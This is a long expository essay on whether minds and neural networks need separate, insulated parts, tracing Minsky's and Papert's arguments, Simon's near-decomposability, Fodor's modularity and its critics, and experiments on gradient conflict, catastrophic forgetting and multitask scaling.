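Minsky thought that symbolic programs and human concepts could run into the same problem. Suppose a child has learned the idea of a container from cups and boxes and begins to apply it to rooms. If the child keeps adjusting a single concept to fit both, the changes that suit rooms may spoil what worked for cups, and the damage is greater the more the child's other skills depend on the details of the old concept. Giving rooms a copy of the concept that can develop on its own avoids this damage, but then a discovery about cups, such as that a closed lid keeps things in, no longer carries over to rooms with closed doors. With too many copies, the mind accumulates a lot of knowledge that its parts cannot share.

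Minsky said that too many interactions lead to "confusion and inefficiency" and too much insulation to "incoherency". Separate weights for the rose and the steak had the drawback of too much insulation. He did not say how much of each a mind should have, which presumably depends on how much its tasks have in common.

Programmers had already found a compromise, which Minsky called a virtual copy. The copy of the concept used for rooms would contain only how rooms differ from other containers, and everything else would come from the original. An improvement to the original then reaches both uses, while a change to the copy affects only the one for rooms. Minsky admitted that very little was known about how to do this in a network, but he suggested using K-lines to record features of the network's state of activity.

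For networks that get stuck during training, Minsky proposed imitating gene duplication directly. The program would copy the hidden units that have substantial weights, change one copy of each enough to send it in a new direction, and later remove any copies that had not developed a distinct role. He also suggested replacing a poorly performing unit with two separate recognizers, formed by rearranging its positive and negative inputs, and a third unit to administer them. Both methods use poor results to determine where to add structure. Minsky objected to treating such dead ends merely as nuisances to be escaped by random jumps, because a network that has settled on a compromise between several contexts will give average performance in all of them.

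### What a sum leaves out

Minsky also called the addition inside each unit opaque, because different inputs can produce the same total. The three-input unit received weighted inputs of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, which add up to 0.4. It would have reached the same total if, before weighting, its first input had been 0.5 or its second had been 1, with the other inputs at zero. A part of the network that receives only the total cannot distinguish these three cases. He thought the problem grew with the number of connections per unit.

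Minsky argued that if other parts of the mind cannot tell what went into a result, they can use the network that produced it only as a black box. They can't explain its answers, take out a useful component to build something new, or work out which component caused a mistake. In 1990 he called this the most serious limitation of all. He suspected that even our own brains had never overcome it, and that some of our agencies get around it by watching other agencies and forming rough models of them, "as though they were like miniature scientists".

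Symbolic representations can also obscure useful concepts. Suppose a logical program has to recognize when at least two of four conditions A, B, C and D hold. Written out in a standard form, the test is "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Each piece is clear, but none expresses the idea of "at least two", and a program that compares formulas piece by piece will not detect how similar this one is to "at least three". Minsky argued that solving a hard problem often depends on a good analogy, for which a mind needs concepts of intermediate size. In his view, a representation loses these concepts if it is too distributed or if it consists of too many tiny logical parts.

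The argument from addition is weaker than it looks, because a layer of units can preserve what a single unit loses. If one unit computes x + y and another computes x − y, a later layer with suitable weights can recover both inputs, since half the sum of the outputs is x and half the difference is y. Backpropagation shows that it is sometimes possible to assign blame for mistakes, but it requires access to every weight in the network, and Minsky was concerned with other agencies that lack this access. Experiments are needed to determine whether people or programs can find out what a trained network represents and change one piece of it.

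### Doing several things at once

In their 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons*, which Minsky quoted at length two years later, Minsky and Papert argued that parallel processing and distributed representation often conflict. If a task has two unrelated parts, a system that works on both at once must represent them in two separate agencies, each with half of its resources. If each part then splits into two more, no subtask gets more than a quarter. Repeated division would leave each job with almost nothing, but without it the representations would interfere with each other. The more widely a system distributes each representation, the fewer different things it can do at once.

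They accepted that the two representations can fit together and that their interaction then helps to solve the problem, as when the letters of a smudged word help to identify each other. They thought this interaction would fail most often when a task involves several things of the same kind, because these compete for the same part of the network.

Recursion, in which a process starts a second run of itself before finishing the first, is one case where insulation matters. To understand "the dog that the cat scratched barked", we have to keep the dog in mind while we work out what the cat did, and then come back to the dog. If both clauses use the same units, the second will overwrite the first unless the system has stored the first elsewhere. Minsky thought adding enough short-term memory, such as a stack of temporary K-lines, might easily fix this. He objected to uniform networks that lacked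 such memory.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, used a smaller example to show that putting two tasks into one network can slow learning. A PDP network took 2,232 repetitions to learn to report whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. Papert pointed out that this task combines two simpler ones, responding to (1, 0) and responding to (0, 1). Each of these is much easier to learn alone.

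We can see why insulation matters from the weights of a small network. With the step function, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 responds only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. Swapping the weights makes it respond only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. No single unit can respond to both of these patterns and no others, and averaging the two sets of weights cancels them to zero. A network can insulate the two jobs from each other simply by giving each its own hidden unit, with a third unit that responds if either is active.

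In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) had proved a theorem that depends on the same difficulty. It shows that no machine can determine whether a figure is all in one piece by adding up evidence from detectors that each cover only a small patch of the picture. The proof uses a long figure with two possible shapes at each end. The figure starts in separate pieces. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it in pieces. To classify the figure correctly after each single change, the machine needs that change to raise the total evidence above the threshold for a connected figure. No detector covers both ends, so changing both raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

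Papert added that for certain combinations of tasks, the difficulty of the whole can exceed the difficulty of each part by an arbitrarily large factor. These results hold for machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, and he admitted that the 1969 book had misleadingly suggested that such machines were the heart of connectionism. He thought the results should still put the burden of proof on anyone who assumed that larger networks would escape this difficulty. He also warned that intuitions about keeping things apart can be wrong, since radio signals on many frequencies pass through the same space without confusion and a hologram stores a whole picture in every part of its surface.

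### Papert against a universal mechanism

Papert mainly criticized an assumption he found on both sides of the debate between networks and symbols. Newell believed that all knowledge could be expressed as rules in one special kind of program, and the PDP group expected networks of neuron-like units to provide universal mechanisms. In Papert's view, both made the same category error. All tigers are made of molecules, but a theory of how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes. Similarly, even if every mental process runs on networks of neurons, that fact may not explain how falling in love differs from playing chess. He thought AI should study such differences.

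Papert and Minsky had therefore asked which tasks a perceptron is good at. A small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece. Papert wrote that more than half of their book reports what perceptrons can do. He blamed the book's reception on the field's habit of judging mechanisms as a whole.

The tiger comparison rightly shows that systems built from a common mechanism can differ, but it doesn't show that different abilities need different mechanisms. One learning procedure may produce very different organization for love and for chess, so the connectionists could accept Papert's point and still use backpropagation for both. He would still have a case for studying the tasks, but no longer one against a universal learning method.

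### Four predictions

Between 1988 and 1990 Minsky made four predictions about networks that are definite enough to test.

- Interference will grow with size. When a single, highly connected network learns several tasks of different character, which require conflicting types of representation, "the internal interferences will become worse as the networks are increased in size".
- Serial and recursive tasks will be very hard to train. His examples were counting the objects in a picture and keeping their features apart. The reason he gave was that such tasks require clear separations in memory between very similar things.
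- The uniform, interconnected structure of networks makes them "virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time", at least above the level of basic association.
- Duplicating hidden units will help. When a learning network gets stuck, it should help to copy the hidden units with substantial weights and set one of the copies on a new course.

The first two and the last come from the 1988 report, and the third from the 1990 essay. They are less strict than they may sound. Minsky called the growth of interference a conjecture and wrote that no one could yet know whether he or the network enthusiasts were right. He said that serial tasks would be very hard to learn, not that they would be impossible. His statement that networks would remain "incapable of recursion" referred to networks without adequate memory.

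Minsky's first prediction also leaves open whether the number of tasks stays the same as the network grows. If it does, a larger network has more units for each task, and we might expect less interference. If the number of tasks grows too, the prediction is more plausible, but whether it holds will depend on how fast the tasks and units each increase. A fair test has to use tasks that conflict, because Minsky never denied that related tasks can help each other.

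He also forecast more broadly that uniform, distributed systems would work up to some size and then stop improving, unless they could form clear representations of new concepts and parts. But he did not specify that size, and in 1990 he allowed that the size at which such systems fail might be "quite large enough for our purposes". This makes the forecast hard to refute, since a network that succeeds at one size could still fail at a larger one.

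### What Minsky granted to networks

In the same report Minsky listed the virtues of networks. They can learn by extremely simple procedures, often find useful generalizations automatically, match patterns well despite noise, resist damage because they are redundant, and can be very fast. They are especially good at judgments that depend on many weak and largely independent pieces of evidence, which logical programs handle very badly. He also acknowledged that some recent networks had developed useful representations that nobody had specified in advance.

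Minsky asked whether researchers should work down from reasoning or up from networks, and answered that "we must use both". He wanted some networks to supervise the learning of others, so that the lower networks would form more orderly representations that the higher ones could use. Symbolic AI would contribute its methods of dividing a problem into smaller ones, and networks would find new representations, which symbolic programs were poor at doing.

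Near the end, Minsky made his largest concession, writing that most of the knowledge in a Society of Mind system lies in the connections between its processes and not in symbolic expressions. This is close to the connectionists' view. A K-line, for instance, stores a memory as a set of connections. Minsky differed from them over what pattern the connections should form and whether training alone would produce it. The AbeBooks description of the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* states the open problem in terms that both sides could accept, as understanding how "agents" with individuality can emerge in a network.

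### A theory that few people built

The most damaging criticism of *The Society of Mind* is that hardly anyone has tried to build what it describes. Singh, who worked with Minsky and admired the book, wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, and that most AI researchers had not pursued similar theories. He contrasted it with Soar, a program in which Newell and his colleagues tried to reproduce human thinking with a small set of mechanisms. Soar had gone through a series of working versions, while the Society of Mind had none.

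Singh blamed this partly on how Minsky wrote. The book presents the theory in fragments, at several levels of detail, and leaves others to work out much of the mechanism. Researchers built some of the pieces. Pattie Maes designed a planning system out of interacting agents, and Robert Hearn wrote a programming language based on K-lines and used related elements to control a simulated robot. Others adopted an idea from the K-line theory, that a program facing a familiar problem should recall its whole earlier search, including failed attempts, and not only the solution. None of these projects put many different agencies under managers and compared the result with a uniform system, so they could not show whether insulation works as Minsky hoped.

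The nearest thing to such a test was the blackboard system, in which several specialized programs read from and write to a shared store of partial results. Singh reports serious difficulties in controlling these systems, and he knew of none with hundreds of specialists. He took this as a sign that they needed better managers, as Minsky had argued, but it is equally good evidence that managers are hard to design. Minsky saw that every decision about one agency would place new demands on several others, and that the designers would have to decide "who will watch those watchers". A society of agencies has less interference inside each part, but its designers must solve a coordination problem that a single network trained on all its tasks does not have in the same form.

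## The case for mental modules in psychology and biology

Like Minsky, Herbert Simon expected the mind to be divided. Simon, an economist who worked with Newell on some of the first AI programs, gave a general reason to expect divisions in anything complicated. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains this reason with a parable about two watchmakers.

### Hora and Tempus

Both men make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both often have to stop to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he starts again. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and finally joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

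Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus completes a watch about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and each failure costs him about 100 parts' work on average. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but about nine attempts in ten succeed (0.99¹⁰), and a failure costs him only about five parts' work. Simon combines these figures to estimate how much longer Tempus takes:

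(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

This shortcut underestimates Hora's work, because it counts five parts for every attempt when a successful one uses ten. If we count every part that either man tries to add, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the true ratio is nearer 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

Simon argued that evolution can build a complex organism in a reasonable time only if there are stable intermediate forms along the way, though he did not take the numbers seriously as biology. No designer has to plan these forms, since chance can produce the combinations and the stable ones survive to become parts of something larger. We find parts within parts throughout nature because hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

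The parable applies less well to a network in training, which keeps its learned weights when training stops. Simon's example of a safe comes closer. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Backpropagation provides something like a click for each weight, but in a dense network the best setting for one weight depends on the others, so it changes as training adjusts them.

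### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the room next door has two at 14 and 6. A few hours later, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. Several days later, both are at 15. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later changes.

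This condition would let Minsky's managers work from summaries. If the fourth cubicle were strongly connected to the first, a room's average temperature would no longer be enough to determine its effect on neighbouring rooms.

Simon wrote that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, yet he found the pattern in molecules, business firms and much of the economy. The parts need not be close together in space, since nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. He also noted that consumption is an exception within the economy, because its strong links to most other sectors prevent a clean separation from them. Fodor thought that the part of the mind that thinks is a similar exception.

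### Fodor's modules

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, set out to revive faculty psychology, the view that mental life depends on many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. He applied the idea to "input systems", which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world that thought can use. He counted the understanding of speech among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module:

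- It deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or the structure of sentences.
- It runs automatically. An English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
- The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, taking about half a second or less.
- It is encapsulated, so it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
- Its outputs are shallow: it may identify a dog, but not a proton.
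- It has its own neural circuitry.
- It breaks down in characteristic ways.
- It develops on a characteristic schedule, as language does in children.

A module needs to have most of these features to an interesting degree. Encapsulation matters most, and it helps explain some of the others. A system with little information to search can work fast, and one with no access to our wishes will run whether or not we want it to.

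Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explains encapsulation by comparing perception with a reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger at your eye, you blink even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Perception is more intelligent than a reflex, because the light that reaches the eye is compatible with many scenes and the visual system has to add information of its own to settle on one. Many psychologists concluded that perception can use anything a person knows. Fodor replied that it may have access only to a limited stock of information, like a special-purpose computer with its own database.

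Fodor's main evidence was that visual illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. They still look unequal after we have measured them, even if we want the illusion to go away. Fodor thought it was good design that what we see does not change with what we know or want, since "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals".

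The illusion shows that at least one relevant belief fails to reach at least one perceptual process, and Fodor claimed little more than that for it. In a commentary printed with the précis, David Caplan of the Montreal Neurological Institute suggested that a system might seem encapsulated because most of what we know has no bearing on its task. Few facts about the world, for example, help identify the grammatical structure of a sentence. This explanation works well for grammar but poorly for the Müller-Lyer lines, because a ruler reading is exactly the information the visual system needs.

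Upbringing seems to affect how susceptible people are to the Müller-Lyer illusion. In a comparison of cultures that Segall, Campbell and Herskovits published in 1966, Western adults were more susceptible than most others, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. This is evidence against a visual system fixed at birth, but the system could still be encapsulated, since years of looking at a particular environment may change a module even if a newly acquired belief cannot.

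Encapsulation is also compatible with some of the connectionists' evidence. Fodor allowed the language module to contain a grammar and a vocabulary, so a network that uses the word "WORK" to identify a smudged K could lie entirely inside one module. An experiment from 1970 is harder to reconcile with encapsulation. A noise replaced the first sound of a word, leaving "*eel", and listeners reported hearing "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. Both words are in the vocabulary, so knowledge about axles and oranges must have influenced which one they reported. But that knowledge may have affected their guesses rather than their hearing.

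### Whether belief alters perception

Many experimenters have tried to show that beliefs and desires change perception itself. In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children overestimated the coins' size more than rich children did. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the sizes from memory, and interest faded. Interest returned in the 1990s, and Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects. If even a few of these papers were right, perception would lack Fodor's most important mark of a module. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of them establishes that beliefs or desires change perception.

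Firestone and Scholl named one of their tests after the painter El Greco, whose figures are strangely elongated. An eye defect that made him see the world stretched would not explain this, although some people used to think it did. He would have seen his canvas stretched as well, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that rooms look darker to people who have been thinking about something unethical they did. The original subjects rated the room's brightness with a number. In the new version, subjects matched it to one of several grey patches, which should have looked darker too if the effect were visual. They still chose a darker patch, so the effect cannot have been visual.

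Other effects depended on what the subjects thought the experimenter wanted. People wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but this effect vanished when researchers told them the backpack held monitoring equipment. In another study, a photograph of a Black face looked darker than one of a white face with the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two photographs until most observers thought the faces were of the same race. These observers still judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so something in the image other than perceived race was enough to produce the difference.

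Effects of memory can also be mistaken for effects on perception. People identify briefly flashed words about morality more accurately than unrelated words, and some psychologists took this to mean that moral words are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about clothing. They attribute the advantage to the relations among the words, since reading "robe" makes "slippers" easier to retrieve from memory.

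These results are strong evidence against particular studies and put the burden of proof on anyone who reports a new effect, but they do not prove that belief never alters perception. Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that race may still contribute to the effect with the original photographs, and that they have fewer test cases for their claim that shifts of attention explain many other findings. They treat such shifts as changes to visual input, much like eye movements. That is reasonable when someone looks at a different corner of an ambiguous cube, but they grant that attention may sometimes interact with perception more deeply.

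They also set aside the influence of one sense on another, because it does not involve beliefs. For example, a single flash can look like two if two beeps accompany it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible single module that would handle both sight and hearing, so the senses appear to be less isolated from each other than vision is from belief.

The philosopher Andy Clark doubts that any barrier separates higher levels of the brain from lower ones. On the theory he favours, higher levels constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and only the errors in these predictions travel upwards. Zoe Drayson has replied that each level may influence the one directly below it without this influence reaching all the way down. A brain could then have many downward connections and still keep distant levels separate, which is close to what Minsky proposed with his level-bands.

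### Why Fodor left reasoning undivided

Fodor thought that the systems with which we form beliefs and solve problems could not be modules. He compared them to science, where a fact from any field may turn out to be relevant to any other, as astronomy has been to archaeology. Scientists also prefer theories that are simple and fit with everything else they believe, which nobody can judge by looking at one belief at a time. An encapsulated system has access to too little information to draw on every field or to judge theories in this way.

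Critics can object that ordinary thinking is less thorough than science. This weakens the comparison between the two, but it does not show that ordinary thinking is encapsulated, because even everyday thinking often combines facts from unrelated subjects.

Fodor complained that AI researchers had tried to explain thought with a "baroque proliferation" of special-purpose devices, such as scripts, plans and Minsky's frames. Fodor had no better theory. He believed that scientists make progress on systems they can take apart, and he proposed as a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

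### Massive modularity

In the 1990s a group of evolutionary psychologists and philosophers argued that reasoning is modular as well. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that our ancestors repeatedly had to solve certain problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. They argued that specialized mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have given us many of them. The comparison with general mechanisms is the weak point because, as Richard Samuels has argued, a few general mechanisms might do equally well if they could consult a library of specialized programs.

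The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in an argument closer to Simon's, says that evolution builds complex organisms through small changes, which works only if one part can change without disrupting the rest. Critics reply that many traits are linked. For example, the number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and evolution may be unable to enlarge one area of the brain without enlarging others. Minsky's example of the shared gene shows that such links have disadvantages, but these cases suggest that they often persist anyway.

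Carruthers also argues from the limits of computation. One hundred independent beliefs can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, so no brain can check its beliefs for consistency by going through every combination. He concludes that each mental process must lack access to much of what the mind knows. But a process can have access to everything and still consult only a little of it. The argument shows that the mind needs a good way to search, which may or may not involve restricting what each process can access.

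Fodor's reply in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) included what he called the input problem. Suppose one module reasons about social exchanges and another about falling objects. Some mechanism has to determine which module should process a given scene, so it must be able to handle scenes of both kinds. That makes it more general than either module, so the mind cannot consist only of specialized modules.

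H. Clark Barrett replied that no dispatcher is necessary. Perceptual systems could post their results in a shared workspace, where each specialist would respond only to those that fit it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. This answers Fodor's objection in principle, but it closely resembles the blackboard systems that AI researchers had found hard to control.

Dan Sperber thought that Fodor's new arguments on the whole supported the position they attacked (*In Defense of Massive Modularity*, 2001). Steven Pinker, whose *How the Mind Works* had provoked Fodor's title, replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor's own notion of computation covers parallel and analogue systems as well as conventional programs. Parallel systems such as the PDP group's networks can let many pieces of knowledge affect a conclusion without examining them one by one, so connectionism might explain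 the kind of reasoning that Fodor thought nobody could explain.

The two sides often mean different things by "module". In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban require only functional specialization. By that standard, even the family-tree network of 1986 had modules, and a connectionist could accept massive modularity. Carruthers uses a stricter definition in *On Fodor's Problem*, where he describes modules as separable parts whose processing is significantly encapsulated, although they can use some outside information. He says that only some modules are evolved adaptations.

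### How these divisions compare with Minsky's

| View | What is kept apart | How much of the mind is divided | Whether the divisions are innate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Strong interactions, which stay mostly within each part | Any complex system, at several levels | No specific claim about minds |
| Fodor | Information | Perception and language, but not reasoning | Largely |
| Massive modularity | Functions, and in some versions part of the information | All or nearly all of it | Some are, and views differ on how many |
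| Minsky | Functions, representations and learning, with few connections between agencies | All of it, including reasoning | Partly, since new agencies also develop through learning |

Fodor and Minsky worried about different problems. Encapsulation keeps beliefs from distorting current perception, but it doesn't protect what a module has already learned. A perfectly encapsulated language module could still lose some of its first language while learning a second if both used the same weights. Carruthers's parts, which evolution can change one at a time, are closer to what Minsky wanted. But selection acts on genes over many generations, and Minsky also needed parts that could change separately as an individual learns.

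## Do different tasks interfere inside one network, and does size make it worse?

Whether a person's skills need separate parts to change separately depends on what happens when the skills share weights. We can see the problem of interference in a network with one weight and two tasks.

### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose the error, or loss, for a weight w is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. If the tasks share the weight and count equally, the total loss is 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. If each task has its own weight, task A can use 1 and task B can use −1, and both losses are 0. The shared gene in Minsky's example was constrained in the same way.

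During training, the conflict appears as a disagreement about direction. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Here the gradients are 2(w − 1) for A and 2(w + 1) for B. At w = 0 they are −2 and 2, so a step that helps A raises w and a step that helps B lowers it. With many weights, we take the dot product of the two gradients, multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. A small step of size η that follows A's gradient changes the loss on B by about

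−η (g_A · g_B)

If the dot product of the gradients for tasks A and B is positive, a step for A also helps B. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step for A makes B worse.

Such a conflict may be temporary. At w = 3 the gradients are 4 and 8, so lowering w reduces both losses, and the gradients take opposite signs only once w falls below 1. Gradients can also conflict when one setting of the weights solves both tasks. Suppose a second weight, v, affects only task B, whose loss becomes (w + v + 1)². Then w = 1 and v = −2 give zero loss on both tasks. At w = v = 0 the gradients are (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and their dot product is −4, yet alternating training between the tasks will reach the solution.

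*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) reviews several engineering methods for reducing these conflicts. A method that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020 removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other task's gradient. This can't help if the network has too few weights for both tasks. In the one-weight example, it would remove both gradients entirely, and training would stop as soon as w was between −1 and 1.

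Sharing helps when the tasks are similar or the data are scarce. Suppose we don't know the best values, 1 and −1, and have to estimate them from n examples of each task. Each example gives the right value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 4. With separate weights, the expected loss on each task is 16/n. With a shared weight it is 1 + 8/n, because pooling the examples halves the loss from noise but forces a compromise between the two values. With four examples per task, sharing gives a loss of 3 and separate weights give 4. With sixteen, sharing gives 1.5 and separate weights give 1. Even tasks that need opposite values can benefit from a shared weight with fewer than eight examples of each.

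### Recognizing an object and locating it

Primates identify objects in one pathway of the visual cortex and locate them in another. *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989) used small networks to investigate why. Each image showed one of nine 3 × 3 shapes at one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 "retina", for a total of 81 images. The network had to output both the shape and its position. In some networks, every hidden unit fed all the outputs. In others, the hidden units were split into two groups, one feeding only the shape outputs and the other only the position outputs.

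The divided networks developed more efficient internal representations than the undivided networks, but only when both groups had enough units. A badly divided network could therefore do worse than an undivided one.

In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan let the division of tasks between networks emerge during training. They gave the same images to three networks with 36, 18 and no hidden units. The networks competed, and the one with the smallest error on an example did most of the learning from it. A fourth network, a forerunner of the router in a mixture of experts, learned which of the three to rely on. Finding the position is the easier task and needs no hidden units. In every run, the network without hidden units learned the position task and one of the others learned the shape task. The fourth network received a label identifying the task, so the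 system had to match networks to tasks but did not have to discover that there were two.

In related 1991 work with Andrew Barto, Jacobs and Jordan argued that this arrangement also speeds up learning, reduces crosstalk and forgetting, and improves generalization. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, objects that it is hard to set up such a system without a built-in bias towards modules. Bullinaria instead simulated the evolution of ordinary networks. Each network in a population learned the shape and position tasks, the best learners reproduced, and the division of the hidden units could change from one generation to the next. Divided networks evolved when learning reduced the squared error, as it had for Rueckl and colleagues, but undivided networks evolved and did even better when learning reduced cross-entropy, another measure of error.

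The size of the corrections may explain this. For a logistic output o and a target t, training on squared error corrects the unit's total input in proportion to (o − t)·o(1 − o), while training on cross-entropy corrects it in proportion to (o − t). Suppose that training on one task has pushed an output for the other to 0.99 when it should be 0. The correction is then about 0.0098 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy, which is about a hundred times as large. A network trained on squared error therefore recovers more slowly from such mistakes and has more to gain from a barrier that prevents them.

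The advantage of separate streams in 1989 was thus partly an effect of the learning rule. Streams may also separate for reasons other than interference. Bowers and Bullinaria later simulated networks grown from artificial stem cells, and no modules appeared until they limited the length of the connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. The visual pathways of a primate might therefore be separate because long nerve fibres take more resources to grow and maintain, even if the two tasks would not interfere much with each other.

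### Learning one task after another

All these networks practised both tasks throughout training. The results are much worse if practice on the first task stops before the second begins. With a single weight, training on A moves w to 1, and training on B then moves it to −1, where the loss on A is 4, compared with 1 under a compromise.

A spare weight does not prevent the damage. In the example with the second weight v, training on A alone brings w to 1 and leaves v at 0. Training then switches to B alone. Both weights affect B equally, so they fall by equal amounts until w = 0 and v = −1, where B's loss is zero but A's has risen from 0 to 1. Alternating between the tasks would have found w = 1 and v = −2, which suits both. Training on B alone misses this solution because B's gradient contains no information about A.

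In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used simple arithmetic to demonstrate catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old learning when a network learns something new. As French recounts in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1999), they trained a network on 17 sums involving the number 1 until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving the number 2. Within five rounds of practice on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell to 20%, and by fifteen rounds it could not answer any of them. A second experiment imitated a study in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues but different answers. People forget the first list gradually and still remember about half of it at the end, but the network again lost it abruptly. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in networks of several types and sizes.

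In 1995 McClelland, of the PDP group, the neuroscientist Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain avoids this problem by having two memory systems that learn at different speeds. In their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores each new experience quickly. It then reactivates the memory many times, for instance during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn it slowly, mixed in with other experiences. The theory explains why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose memories of recent events but keep much older ones.

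One of their simulations used a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including birds that fly and fish that swim. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims. When the network practised only the facts about penguins, it learned them quickly but lost some of what it knew about other animals. When it practised the new facts mixed with the old ones, it learned more slowly but forgot little.

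The hippocampus can learn quickly because few of its neurons are active at a time. If each memory activates a random half of the units in a network, any two memories share half their active units. If each memory activates a random 1%, any two share only 1% of their active units, so storing one barely affects the other. But a network with so little overlap will generalize poorly, which is why the theory needs a second system with overlapping representations.

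Leading connectionists had therefore concluded that interference calls for two systems that learn separately. This conceded only part of the case for insulation, because the two systems differ in how fast they learn rather than in what they do, unlike Minsky's agencies. Within the neocortex, knowledge of penguins, salmon and robins still shares the same weights, and the remedy for interference there is to mix old and new examples.

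### Larger networks that learn many tasks together

Minsky predicted in 1988 that different kinds of tasks would interfere with each other more as a single network grew. Researchers have since tested this by training networks of several sizes on one task or on many.

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured interference in networks that translate between English and 15 other languages. For each language they calculated

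I = (L_one − L_many) / L_one

where L_one is the loss of a network trained on that language alone and L_many is the loss of a network of the same size trained on several. If the first loss is 2.0 and the second 2.1, I is −0.05, and the negative sign means that the other languages interfere. A positive value means that they help, which Shaham and colleagues call synergy.

They trained networks of four sizes to translate from English into Spanish. The 15 million English-Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data, and the rest covered other languages. Those languages interfered severely with Spanish in networks with 11 million and 44 million weights. At 176 million weights the interference was gone, and at about 700 million the other languages clearly helped. In another test, the largest network had only 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as much data in other languages.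 Its loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than that of a network trained on Spanish alone.

When Spanish data were plentiful, Chinese affected Spanish about as much as French did, although French is closely related to Spanish and Chinese is not. Adding fourteen languages did no more harm than adding one when the amount of other data was held constant. The size of the network relative to the amount of data mattered much more. A network with a quarter of the weights and a quarter of the Spanish data went from synergy to interference at the same mixture of languages as the larger network.

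Minsky could reply that translating into Spanish and translating into French are not tasks of different character. Speech and text are less alike, at least in how networks receive them. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including images, speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules. They modelled the loss of a network trained on two kinds of data, i and j, as

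average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

N is the number of weights, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the amounts of each kind of data. C is the most that the two kinds can help each other, and the last two terms represent competition between them. The constants A, B, C, α and β depend on which two kinds are paired.

Fitting this formula to data could never have confirmed Minsky's prediction, because the competition in the formula always shrinks as N grows. A forecast that Aghajanyan and colleagues tested is better evidence. They used results from smaller networks to calculate that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens, the small pieces into which they divide the data. They then trained a network with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text networks that had 30 billion weights each, twice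 as many in total. They ran this test on only one pair of data types.

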